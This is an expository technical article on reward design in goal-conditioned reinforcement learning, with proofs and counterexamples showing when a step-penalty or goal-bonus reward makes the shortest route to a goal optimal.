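# Reward specification in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: when a reward function agrees with a goal

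## Goals, rewards and what it means for them to agree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent is usually a program that controls a robot or a player in a game. In the ordinary setting, the agent has one task, which the reward defines. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach any goal from a set, and the agent receives the current goal as an input along with its observation of the world. Much of the work concerns robots, where an arm that can put a box anywhere on a table is more useful than one that can put it in only one spot.

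The designer of a goal-conditioned agent describes success in both the goal and the reward, and these descriptions can disagree. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats matching them as an open problem, because an agent that maximises a designed reward often fails to achieve the intended goal. The reward agrees with the goal when, for any goal someone sets, the actions that maximise reward are exactly those that reach that goal in the fewest steps.

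### A grid with a movable goal

As an example, an agent moves on a grid of three columns and three rows, with each cell written as (column, row). The *state* is the cell the agent is in. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right. Each action moves it one cell, except that a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Before each attempt, or *episode*, someone picks a goal cell. The episode starts with the agent in (1, 1) and ends when the agent enters the goal cell or after 20 steps, whichever comes first.

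A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from the current state and goal. From (1, 1), a good policy chooses to move right when the goal is (3, 1) and up when the goal is (1, 3). The state is the same in both cases, so a policy that did not take the goal as input would fail in one of them.

After every step the agent receives a reward. One common choice is the *step penalty*, which many papers call the binary reward. It is 0 if the new state satisfies the goal and −1 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with each reward multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the goal is (3, 1), the direct route takes two steps, with rewards −1 and 0, and its return is −1. A detour through the middle row takes four steps, and its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0 = −2.71. Another common choice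 is the *goal bonus*, which is 1 if the new state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the return is 0.9 for the direct route and 0.729 for the detour. Under either reward, the shorter of these two routes has the higher return.

### The goal-satisfaction relation

In the grid, it is obvious what reaching the goal means. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2022), a workshop paper first presented in 2020, defines this formally for the general case. The paper is about training agents while an opponent interferes with them, and the formal definitions are in its appendix. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. They add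 a goal space G and a goal-satisfaction relation, SAT, which is a set of pairs. SAT(s, g) holds when state s satisfies goal g. The reward now depends on the goal as well as on the step, and is written R((s, a, s′), g) for a step from s to s′ by action a under goal g.

Existing learning algorithms expect an ordinary decision process. Purves and colleagues therefore convert the new kind into the old by treating each pair of a state and a goal as a single state:

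GMDP(S, G, A, T, R, SAT) ≡ MDP(S × G, A, T\*, R\*)

T\*((s, g), (s′, g) | a) = T(s, s′ | a)

R\*((s, g), a, (s′, g)) = R((s, a, s′), g)

The nine-cell grid with nine possible goals becomes a process with 81 states, each pairing a cell with a goal. No action changes the goal, so the states form nine separate copies of the grid, one for each goal. This construction is standard. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) includes a factor in the transition probability that is 1 when the goal stays the same and 0 when it changes.

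SAT appears only on the left of the equivalence. An algorithm that works on the paired process learns only from R\*, so SAT influences it only to the extent that the designer built R from SAT. Purves and colleagues note in a footnote that a policy that is optimal for the paired process is optimal for the original one, provided that the reward agrees with SAT. Without that agreement, the conversion yields a policy that optimizes something other than SAT.

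Their formalism also omits the discount factor and any rule for when an episode ends, and researchers choose different ending rules. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), in *A tale of two goals*, make the set of terminal states depend on the goal. A robot falling over ends the episode whatever the goal was. Reaching the target ends it in a maze, but in pole-balancing the pole has to stay upright until time runs out. In *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the process never ends at the goal, and the agent collects a reward each time it returns there or stays. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) connects the ending rule to what the agent's learned values mean. Interpreting the expected return as a measure of steps to the goal assumes that the episode stops on arrival, while interpreting it as a scaled probability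 of being at the goal does not. A reward can therefore agree with SAT under one ending rule but not under another.

### One goal per state, or several

Purves and colleagues distinguish two forms of SAT. In the simpler form, each state satisfies exactly one goal. In their example, the agent must move a single object to a position. If the object is at (x, y), the state satisfies only the goal (x, y), so SAT(s, g) holds exactly when s = g. The nine-cell grid has this form, and so does the bit-flipping puzzle used as a test case in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), in which the state is a string of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. *Hindsight Experience Replay* also allows goals that fix only part of the state. If the state is a point (x, y) and the goal is a value of x, each state still satisfies one goal, but a whole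 line of states satisfies each goal.

In the other form, a state may satisfy several goals at once, or none. Purves and colleagues give the example of a scene with a red and a green cylinder. If each stands on its target, the state satisfies both the goal of moving the red cylinder to its target and the goal of moving the green cylinder to its target. The setting comes from *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in which an agent pushes coloured objects around a simulated scene until a sentence about the scene is true. They write satisfaction as a function Ψ(s, g), which is 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise. A sentence such as "red ball in front of blue cube" is true of infinitely many arrangements, some of which look very different from one another.

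The simple form, in which the state must match the goal exactly, is rarer than it looks. In the robot-arm tasks of *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), a box counts as delivered when it is within 5 cm of the target, so any one position of the box satisfies every target within 5 cm of it. An exact match is practical in a grid or a string of bits, but in a continuous world the designer has to choose a tolerance, and that choice becomes part of SAT.

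### The agreement condition

Purves and colleagues use SAT to define agreement. The actions with the highest return must be "exactly those actions that achieve the goal in the fewest steps", whichever goal is set. To state this formally for a deterministic environment, let d(s, g) be the smallest number of steps from s to a state that satisfies g. An action is *fastest* if it leads to a state s′ with d(s′, g) = d(s, g) − 1. Let Q\*(s, g, a) be the highest return the agent can still get after taking action a in state s under goal g. The reward agrees with SAT if, for every goal g and every state s that does not yet satisfy g but can still reach it, the actions with the largest Q\*(s, g, a) are exactly the fastest actions.

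A reward can fail to match the goal exactly in two ways. The first is to let slower actions maximise return along with the fastest ones. If the reward is 0 at every step, every action maximises return, even walking into the wall for 20 steps. The second is to exclude some of the fastest actions. Suppose we add 0.01 for every upward move to the step penalty and set the goal to (3, 3). From (1, 1), up and right are equally fast, but discounting makes the bonus worth more when it comes early, so only up maximises return. The agent still arrives in four steps, but the reward does not agree with SAT because it rules out an equally short route.

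*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for tasks defined as sets of acceptable policies. A reward meets the strict standard if all acceptable policies tie for the highest return from the start and every other policy gets less. It meets the looser standard if every acceptable policy gets a higher return from the start than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies' returns differ. The reward with the extra 0.01 meets only the looser standard. Agreement is strict in the same way, but it applies at every state from which the agent can reach the goal, not only at the start.

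In a finite environment, some reward with this property always exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state, with at least one per state. "Always go in the same direction" can't be described this way, because a list that allows both always going left and always going right would also allow going left in one state and right in another. Fastest routes can, because any mixture of fastest actions is still a fastest route. The corresponding reward is 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. But to write it down, the designer must already know the shortest route between every pair of states, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. It is therefore more useful to ask which rewards agree with the goal when the designer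 computes them without knowing the routes.

"Fewest steps" makes speed part of the standard. If the goal bonus is used with γ = 1 and the episode ends on arrival, the return is 1 for both a two-step route and an 18-step route. An agent that maximises this return reaches the goal but may take the longer route, so the reward does not agree with the goal. The major benchmarks apply the same standard of speed. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) state the objective as reaching any state from any other in the minimum number of time steps. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use the step penalty as the benchmark convention and take maximising return under it to amount to minimising steps. When moves have random outcomes, an action no longer has a single route length, so "fewest" needs a further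 decision, which Purves and colleagues do not make.

"Regardless of the goal" excludes rewards that work only for particular goals. Suppose γ is 0.9 again, and the agent receives 1 for every step that ends in the corner (3, 3) and 0 for every other step, whatever the current goal. When the goal is (3, 3), this reward is the same as the goal bonus and the shortest routes earn the most, so testing only that goal would not reveal a problem. With any other goal, the episode does not end at the corner, so the agent earns the most by going there and pushing against the wall until the 20 steps run out, without ever entering the goal cell.

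Agreement also concerns only the best behaviour. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook grid that has a goal cell and a fire cell. If the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible, an agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves its starting cell have both failed, and the definition does not rank them. A reward can therefore agree with SAT and still rank these failures in a way the designer would reject. This matters whenever training stops short of the optimum.

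Purves and colleagues give the definition but no theorem. They say it is easy to see that the step penalty agrees with SAT in any goal-conditioned environment, although their own appendix describes a world with a pit that ends the game. They also list distance-based rewards, but all their experiments use the step penalty, with a discount factor of 0.9. The experiments compare training methods and opponents, mostly by success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent reached its goal. Because the reward never varies, they don't test the agreement condition.

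### Two separate mismatches

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who first decides what the task is and then finds a reward that conveys it to a learner, Bob. Alice would define SAT in the first step and the reward in the second, and she could make a mistake in either.

Whether a reward agrees with SAT is a mathematical question that a proof or counterexample can settle once someone has specified the states, the transitions, SAT, the reward, the discount factor and the ending rule. In practice the designer also needs a *success test*, which can be a sensor, program or model that stands in for SAT during training. Jiang and colleagues mention a program, a human supervisor and a model that answers questions about images as possible ways to judge whether a sentence is true of a scene. Such a judge can return a *false positive*, passing a state that fails the goal, or a *false negative*,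 failing a state that satisfies it. A reward computed from these wrong results then departs from SAT even if the reward formula is sound.

The other mismatch is between SAT and the *intended goal*, which is what the designer wants. No proof can rule out this mismatch, because the intended goal is not part of the formalism. In the pen task of Plappert and colleagues, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target orientation, and SAT ignores rotation about the pen's long axis. That is sensible for a plain pen, but it would be a mistake if the pen had a label that must face upward, and the step penalty would reproduce that mistake.

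Serris and colleagues studied a subtler case, in which a planner gives the agent a chain of intermediate goals and the agent heads for each as quickly as possible. The goals often fix only part of the state, for example where a robot's centre of mass should be but not the position of its limbs, so the agent can arrive in a posture from which it cannot reach the next goal. Each arrival satisfies SAT, but the designer wanted the agent to complete the whole chain. Serris and colleagues redefined the task so that the policy takes the next two goals as input and the agent earns reward for both. In most of their navigation and pole-balancing tests, this made training more stable and reduced the experience the agent needed.

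Some researchers do not separate the goal from the reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a pair, a compact description together with its own reward function, so there is no separate SAT for the reward to disagree with. This definition suits agents that invent their own goals, and it can express goals that have no sharp line between success and failure. Its drawback is that every error becomes a mismatch between the reward and somebody's intention, including errors that a mathematical check could have caught.

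### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can cover every state and every goal at once, and *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) gives a typical one. It compares the best return after the shortest-path action with the best return after a worse action, and splits the difference into the gain in immediate reward and the discounted gain from being closer to the goal. Both terms are positive, so an agent that always takes the highest-value action follows the shortest path. The result depends on the proof's assumptions about the environment, and it describes the optimal policy, which training may never find.

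Experiments show what training finds, but success rates depend on more than the reward. On the bit-flipping puzzle with the step penalty, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard algorithm could handle at most 13 bits, but handled 50 when it also replayed failed attempts as if the state it had reached had been the goal. Sakib and colleagues raised success on a large simulated maze from 32 to 84 per cent by giving the agent a richer encoding of its own position, without changing the learning objective. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward disagrees with SAT, and a high one is weak evidence that it agrees, because success rates don't measure how long the agent took to reach the goal. An informative experiment would vary only the reward and measure the number of steps to the goal.

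Surveys can show which rewards designers use and which failures they report, but not what caused a particular failure. An incident report can establish that a mismatch happened in a working system. Such reports can't show how often mismatches happen, because nobody files them for systems without one. They are most useful when they record the reward, the success test and the designer's intention separately. If one of these is missing, readers often can't tell where the fault lay.

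## Proof that a penalty per step favours the shortest route

Purves and colleagues' claim that the step penalty always agrees with SAT can be proved under three assumptions: every action's outcome is certain, the agent can reach the goal from its current state, and the episode ends when, and only when, the agent enters a state that satisfies the goal. The last assumption rules out the 20-step limit in the grid example and any pit that would end the episode early. If an assumption fails, the step penalty can make the wrong action optimal.

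Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) use almost exactly this setting in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*. They train agents on problems from classical planning, the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known start to a goal. Actions are deterministic, goal states end the episode, and every action earns −1. In a state where no real action applies, they give the agent a dummy action that leaves the state unchanged. The agent therefore keeps receiving −1 at each step and can't avoid the penalty by getting stuck.

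### From the length of a route to the best action

Suppose the agent follows a route on which the d-th action is the first to satisfy the goal. Each of the first d − 1 actions earns −1 and the last earns 0. For a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the return is a geometric series:

−1 − γ − γ² − … − γ^(d−2) = −(1 − γ^(d−1))/(1 − γ)

Making the route one step longer adds another penalty, −γ^(d−1), so the return falls as d grows. In the nine-cell grid with γ = 0.9 and the goal at (3, 2), the shortest route from (1, 1) takes three steps and returns −(1 − 0.81)/0.1 = −1.90. A five-step route returns −(1 − 0.6561)/0.1 = −3.44. An agent that never arrives gets −1/(1 − γ) = −10, which is lower than the return of any route that reaches the goal.

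Agreement is a condition on actions, so the proof needs one more step. Let s′ be the state that action a leads to. The best route from there takes d(s′, g) steps, which makes the whole route 1 + d(s′, g) steps long. Putting this length into the formula gives

Q\*(s, g, a) = −(1 − γ^d(s′, g))/(1 − γ)

If the agent can't reach the goal from s′, the value is −1/(1 − γ), which is lower still. Q\* is therefore largest for the actions that make d(s′, g) smallest. The smallest possible value of d(s′, g) is d(s, g) − 1, because the first action of a shortest route achieves it, and any action that led closer would give a shorter route from s. So the actions with the largest Q\* are exactly the fastest actions, and all the fastest actions tie. The argument works for any goal, which completes the proof. It doesn't need a finite number of states, because it uses only the fact that distances are whole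 numbers.

The discount factor must be above 0. At γ = 0, every route of two or more steps returns −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Penalising the final action as well does not change the order of the routes. Under Ståhlberg and Geffner's version of the penalty, which does this, the three-step and five-step routes return −2.71 and −4.10.

### The goal bonus gives the same ranking

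Under the goal bonus, the only reward comes with the d-th action, so the return is γ^(d−1). That is 0.81 for the three-step route, 0.66 for the five-step route and 0 for an agent that never arrives. If B is this return, the return under the step penalty is −(1 − B)/(1 − γ), which increases with B. The two rewards therefore rank routes identically, and the proof applies to both.

The goal bonus and the step penalty differ in how far apart they place the values of the routes. Under the step penalty, these differences are divided by 1 − γ, which makes them ten times larger when γ is 0.9. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) computed the difference in value between the best and second-best actions on a row of 60 states with γ = 0.95. It was about 0.0024 under the goal bonus and 0.0485 under the step penalty, close to the expected factor of 1/(1 − 0.95) =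 20. The size of the difference affects how quickly an agent learns, but the best action is the same under both rewards.

### Without discounting, waiting can be free

The two rewards behave differently at γ = 1. With the step penalty, a route of d steps has a return of −(d − 1), and the return of an agent that never arrives falls without limit. The fastest actions still have the highest values, so this reward still agrees with SAT.

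Under the goal bonus, every route that reaches the goal returns 1, and the agent can reach the goal from every cell in the grid. Q\* is therefore 1 for every action, including a move into the outer wall. An agent in (1, 1) that chooses among the actions with the highest value may push against the wall. This leaves it in the same cell with the same values, so it may keep pushing forever. Each push is optimal according to Q\* because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards and collect 1, but an agent that only pushes against the wall collects nothing.

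The best reason for making speed part of the standard is that it ensures the agent reaches the goal. An agent that learns action values picks one action at a time, and it could keep picking actions that leave the goal within reach without ever getting there. If the reward agrees with SAT, each action the agent picks brings it exactly one step closer. Since the distance d(s, g) is a whole number, the agent arrives after d(s, g) steps.

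### Requiring only that the agent arrives

A designer could instead require only that every optimal policy eventually reach the goal. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this requirement also rules out endless delay, because any policy that always picks an action with the highest value is then optimal. The step penalty with an extra 0.01 for every upward move meets this weaker standard in the grid, because all its optimal policies reach the goal.

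The weaker standard makes sense when the fastest route is worse in some other way. Abel and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid with a fire cell, where each move had a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways. They counted only two policies as acceptable, both of which put caution well ahead of taking the fewest steps. Under both, an agent next to the fire aims in a safe direction and relies on a slip to make progress. A standard reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire did not lead the agent to quite the same behaviour.

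Reaching one goal as fast as possible can also make a later goal unreachable. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, consider a robot arm that must move an object to one position and then to another. The fastest way to the first position may be to throw the object, after which the arm may be unable to recover it. They use a small example to prove that this can happen. One action achieves the first goal in a single step but makes the second unreachable. Another achieves the first goal and keeps the second reachable, but each attempt has a probability p of leaving the agent where it was. With enough time for repeated attempts, the second action takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so an agent that minimises the expected number of steps to the first goal chooses the first action for any p above 0. If p is 0.1, this saves only about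 a ninth of a step on average.

In such cases the designer could still require the agent to arrive, and use the rest of the reward to favour careful or recoverable routes. The designer must then decide how much delay is acceptable, because requiring only arrival sets no limit on it.

### Value as time to the goal

The proof also gives a meaning to the agent's learned values. The *value function* V(s, g) is the highest return available from state s under goal g. Under the step penalty, it depends only on the distance to the goal, and we can turn the formula round to recover that distance:

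d(s, g) = 1 + log(1 + (1 − γ)V(s, g))/log γ

With γ = 0.9, a value of −3.439 corresponds to five steps. At long distances, though, the values are close together. Those for 50 and 51 steps differ by less than 0.006, so a small error in a learned value can cause a large error in the distance calculated from it.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, derive this reading for a wider family of rewards. Their agent receives R₊ in states that satisfy the goal and R₋ elsewhere, and once it has arrived it keeps collecting R₊. If k is the number of steps before the first R₊, the return is

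R₋/(1 − γ) + γ^k (R₊ − R₋)/(1 − γ)

This return falls as k grows whenever R₊ is greater than R₋, so maximising it is the same as minimising the time to the goal. Setting R₊ = 0, R₋ = −1 and k = d − 1 gives the step-penalty formula, because collecting 0 for ever gives the same return as stopping.

For other values of R₊, it matters whether the episode stops. If it ends on arrival, the agent collects R₊ only once, and the return becomes

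R₋/(1 − γ) + γ^k (R₊ − R₋/(1 − γ))

Now R₊ has to be greater than R₋/(1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets 0.5 for each step outside the goal and 1 on arrival. Its return is 1 if it arrives at once and 5 if it never arrives, even though the reward for arriving is twice the reward for any other step. The step penalty and the goal bonus both meet this stricter condition, since 0 is greater than −10 and 1 is greater than 0.

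The reading is simplest without discounting. Rupf and colleagues charge 1 for every action until the agent reaches the goal, so −V is the number of steps, or the expected number when outcomes are random. With certain outcomes, this turns the learning problem into a shortest-path problem. If we draw a point for every state and an arrow for every action, d(s, g) is the length of the shortest path along the arrows from s to a state that satisfies g. For any state outside the goal, it obeys the equation

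d(s, g) = 1 + min over a of d(s′, g)

Shortest-path algorithms solve this equation. With the signs reversed, it is also the undiscounted penalty's Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states one step away. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the distance between two states the Minimum Action Distance and notes that it is unknown in advance. A route planner computes this distance from a map, but a reinforcement learning agent has to estimate it from experience.

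When each goal specifies a complete state, these distances obey the triangle inequality, so going through an intermediate state is never shorter than the shortest route. They need not be symmetric, since a one-way door can make the way back longer than the way out. If a goal fixes only part of the state, we can no longer add up the legs in this way, because reaching an intermediate goal doesn't determine which state the next leg starts from, which is the problem with the thrown object.

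### Why an agreeing reward always exists

Rewards other than the step penalty also agree with the goal, some under weaker assumptions. They come from the theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that links sets of optimal policies to lists of permitted actions. Skalse and Abate's proof assumes that γ is strictly between 0 and 1. If permitted actions earn 0 and all others earn −1, a policy that keeps to the list gets the maximum return of 0, and any policy that departs from it gets less. Conversely, for any reward, the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose an action with the highest Q\* in each state, so these actions form the list.

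Here, "optimal" has to mean optimal from every state. Abel and colleagues give an example of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never enters, so no reward can make one better than the other from the start state. The agreement condition avoids this problem because it applies to every state.

To apply the result to goals, we list the fastest actions for each pair of a state and a goal. At least one exists if the goal is reachable, and we permit every action if it isn't. The goal stays the same throughout an episode, so the list for one goal can't interfere with the list for another. Wherever the goal is reachable, the resulting reward gives every fastest action a value of 0 and every other action a value of −1, so it agrees with SAT.

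This reward works even in a world with pits. Stepping into a pit is not a fastest action, so it incurs a penalty of 1, while the route to the goal incurs none. So if the step penalty fails in a world where outcomes are certain, some other reward would have succeeded.

The task "always go in the same direction" has no such list. Abel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an environment that has two states and two actions, where the task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that choose the same action in both states are also optimal. A reward function could express the direction task if the state also recorded the agent's last move, because the list could then permit only a repeat of that move.

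Under the weaker standard of arriving eventually, the same argument shows that no discounted reward makes all the arriving policies optimal and no others. Take the goal (3, 1) in the grid. One arriving policy goes right from (1, 1) and right again from (2, 1). Another goes left from (2, 1), up from (1, 1) and round through the middle row. Any list that permits both also permits a policy that goes right from (1, 1) and left from (2, 1), which shuttles between the two cells for ever. The undiscounted goal bonus makes exactly the arriving policies optimal, since it returns 1 to every policy that arrives and 0 to the rest, but its action values don't distinguish arriving from shuttling. A designer who discounts has to favour some arriving policies over others, and a reward can single out the shortest routes.

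Many other sets of policies have no suitable reward. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Their theorem proves that some environments have tasks that no reward can express. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the theorem as if it held for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or make them equal, and there are no other tasks to express.

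Expressing a full ranking of policies is harder than picking out the best ones. Abel and Ho report a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues, who showed that, under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to outcomes, a reward can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice under risk and a fifth condition on how preferences behave over time. Skalse and Abate prefer to define tasks as rankings, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to compare the policies that it does find. The step penalty does fairly well by that standard, since it ranks all routes that reach the goal by length, although it gives the same return to every route that never reaches it.

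### What the designer needs to know

For the nine-cell grid, a list of fastest actions has to cover 72 pairs of a cell and a different goal cell. If someone builds a wall between (1, 1) and (2, 1), moving right from (1, 1) is no longer a fastest action for the goal (3, 1), and the designer has to correct the list. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a given set of policies whenever such a reward exists, but it also needs the environment's full transition rule as input.

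The step penalty depends only on whether the new state satisfies the goal, so the same formula works before and after someone builds a wall. This is an advantage because Abel and colleagues prove that a fixed set of policies can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. They conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will face. The shortest-route task avoids this restriction because it doesn't fix the policies. When the walls change, the shortest routes change, and so do the policies that maximise return under the step penalty. The designer still has to be able to check each new state against the goal and make sure that the episode ends at the goal and nowhere else.

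## Counterexamples to the penalty per step: early exits, passing goals and chance

In the appendix by Purves and colleagues, falling into a pit ends the game, but the pit has no reward of its own. Their step penalty therefore gives the fall −1, the same as any other state that fails the goal. This refutes their remark that the step penalty agrees with any goal-conditioned environment. Agreement can also fail when episodes continue after the agent reaches the goal, or when actions have uncertain outcomes. In the examples below, γ is 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

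### A pit that costs less than the goal

Suppose the pit is one action away and the goal is five actions away. Falling into the pit gives a return of −1. Walking to the goal gives four penalties and then a 0, for a return of −3.44, so an agent that maximises return jumps into the pit. In general, the agent receives k penalties if it falls into a pit k actions away and d − 1 penalties if it reaches a goal d actions away. The pit has the higher return whenever k is less than d − 1. This condition depends only on the number of penalties, so it is the same for every discount factor above 0, including γ = 1.

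The proof for the certain case relied on the fact that an agent that never arrives keeps paying and gets −10. The pit lets the agent stop paying. The designer can fix this by keeping the episode running after the fall and charging −1 per step for ever. Alternatively, the episode can end with a single charge of −10, which is what the endless penalties would have added up to. If the agent falls in on its k-th action, the single charge gives a return of

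−(1 − γ^(k−1))/(1 − γ) − γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ) = −1/(1 − γ) = −10

A fall then gives a return of −10 no matter how long the agent delays it, and every route to the goal gives a higher return. The dummy action in Ståhlberg and Geffner's planning problems has the same effect.

A single pit penalty that works for every distance to the goal has to grow with γ. It is −100 at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 1 no finite penalty is large enough. A smaller one is enough if the designer knows how far away the goal can be. If the goal is never more than four steps away, the best route always returns at least −2.71, so a pit penalty of −3 is enough.

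The goal bonus doesn't have this problem, because a fall earns 0 and every route to the goal earns a positive return. The two rewards give the same ranking of routes when episodes end only at the goal, but not here, where a fall also ends the episode. The step penalty is the goal bonus minus 1 on every step, and subtracting a constant is harmless only if the agent can't reduce its total penalty by ending the episode somewhere other than the goal. A designer who replaces the goal bonus with the step penalty to widen the gaps between action values may therefore give the agent a reason to jump into pits. Experiments described below measure this bias in trained agents.

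A time limit also ends the episode away from the goal, but the agent can't bring it forward, so it can't use the limit to escape the penalties early as it can with the pit. However, the limit removes the incentive to approach a goal that the agent can't reach in time. With two steps left and the goal three steps away, every action leads to a return of −1.9.

### Goals the agent passes through

In the next example, the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. A car's goal is to be in a parking bay. If it accelerates, it enters the bay on its first action but rolls through, spends the next ten steps outside, and then returns and stops. If it brakes, it enters the bay on its second action and stays there. Accelerating gives a return of −5.86 and braking gives −1. Accelerating reaches the goal sooner, but braking maximises return, so the reward does not agree with the goal. The goal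 bonus ranks the actions the same way, with returns of 4.14 and 9, because every return is exactly 10 higher than under the penalty when the episode never ends.

*Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, a 2026 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, distinguishes two problems with different optimal behaviours. In the usual form of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent can keep moving after it reaches the goal, so it should get there and stay as long as possible. In a *stochastic shortest path* problem, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the best behaviour is to get there as quickly as possible. The post models this ending by changing the transition rule so that the agent can't leave the goal once it arrives. The transitions then depend on the goal, whereas in Purves and colleagues' conversion they depend only on the state and the action.

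Passing goals cause trouble only when more than one state satisfies the goal. Let W be the highest return available from the moment of arrival, including the 0 for the arriving step. A route of d steps then returns

−1/(1 − γ) + γ^(d−1) (W + 1/(1 − γ))

The bracket is positive because the arriving step has no penalty, so at least one of the endless penalties is missing. If W is the same for every route, the return falls as d grows and the shortest route is best. W is always the same when the goal is a single state. In the nine-cell grid, an agent at the centre has no wall to push against, so it has to step out and back and receives −1 on every other step. The shortest route to the centre is still the best, because every route leads to this same alternation. Two states satisfy the car's goal, but the car can stay in only one of them, so W is 0 if it arrives slowly enough to stop and −5.86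 if it rolls through.

CLEVR-Play, one of Purves and colleagues' test environments, has these features. The agent moves a point by changing its velocity, and the step penalty is 0 whenever the point is within 0.1 units of the target, at any speed. If touching the target is enough, the designer can end the episode on arrival. If the car should be parked, SAT is wrong because it accepts a moving car. Adding "at rest" to the goal removes the conflict, because rolling through the target no longer counts as arriving and a stopped car can stay there.

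### Sure arrivals and gambles

In some of Purves and colleagues' experiments, an opponent acts after each of the agent's moves, so the agent's actions have uncertain outcomes. In one of their puzzles, a random opponent roughly doubled the average number of steps the agent needed. The agent may also enter a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) defines a state as a dead end for a particular policy if that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from there, and as a dead end outright if no policy has any chance.

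With certain outcomes and a reachable goal, the shortest route is at least as good as any other by each of the following standards. With uncertain outcomes, they can favour different actions:

- *Probability of success* is the chance that the agent ever satisfies the goal.
- *Expected steps* is the average number of steps it takes to do so.
- *Discounted return* is the average of the discounted sum of rewards, which is what most learning algorithms maximise.

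Suppose an agent can choose between a safe route and two gambles. The safe route always reaches the goal on the tenth action. Gamble A has an even chance of reaching the goal on the first action or entering a dead end, in which case the agent receives a reward of −1 on every step forever. Gamble B has an even chance of reaching the goal on the first action or on the twentieth.

| Choice | Probability of success | Expected steps | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
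|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 100% | 10 | −6.13 | −8.65 |
| Gamble A | 50% | infinite | −5.00 | −50.00 |
| Gamble B | 100% | 10.5 | −4.32 | −8.69 |

At γ = 0.9, both gambles have a higher expected return than the safe route, although gamble A halves the chance of success and gamble B takes longer on average. The dead end already carries the full −10 penalty, as in the repair for the pit, so the cause is discounting itself.

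Gamble A is easiest to understand under the goal bonus, which ranks the choices in the same way. A chance p of arriving at once is worth p, and a sure arrival on action d is worth γ^(d−1). At γ = 0.9 the value of a sure arrival falls below one half at d = 8, so the even chance beats any sure route of eight or more actions. The agent will accept a risk of failure of up to 10 per cent to save one step. At γ = 0.99 it will accept a risk of up to 1 per cent, and the even chance beats only sure routes of at least 70 actions.

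Gamble B has the higher expected return because discounting penalises early delays more than later ones. Under the goal bonus, arriving on the first action instead of the tenth raises the return by 0.61, while arriving on the twentieth instead of the tenth lowers it by 0.25. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes expected discounted utility as risk-seeking over time, meaning that a person with these preferences would rather receive a prize at a random time than for certain at the average time. A designer who discounts builds in this attitude to risk, which few subjects held consistently in an experiment by DeJarnette, Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2020) that the paper cites. Only 2.9 per cent of subjects were risk-seeking in all five choices about timing, and 12.4 per cent were always risk-averse.

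At γ = 0.99, both gambles have a lower expected return than their sure alternatives, but some other gambles still have a higher one. For example, an even chance of arriving on the first or the 200th action has an expected return of −43.2, while a sure arrival on the 100th has a return of −63.0.

Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting, but the two common rewards then measure different things. The step penalty measures the expected number of steps. It works well when the agent is sure to reach the goal, but any chance of a dead end makes the expected return minus infinity. If every policy carries that risk, they all tie, and the agent has no reason to prefer a small risk to a large one. ICLR Blogposts tries to keep the sum finite by considering only policies that have a positive chance of being at the goal at some step. That condition is too weak, because gamble A meets it. In a finite environment,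 a fixed policy's expected return is finite only if the policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

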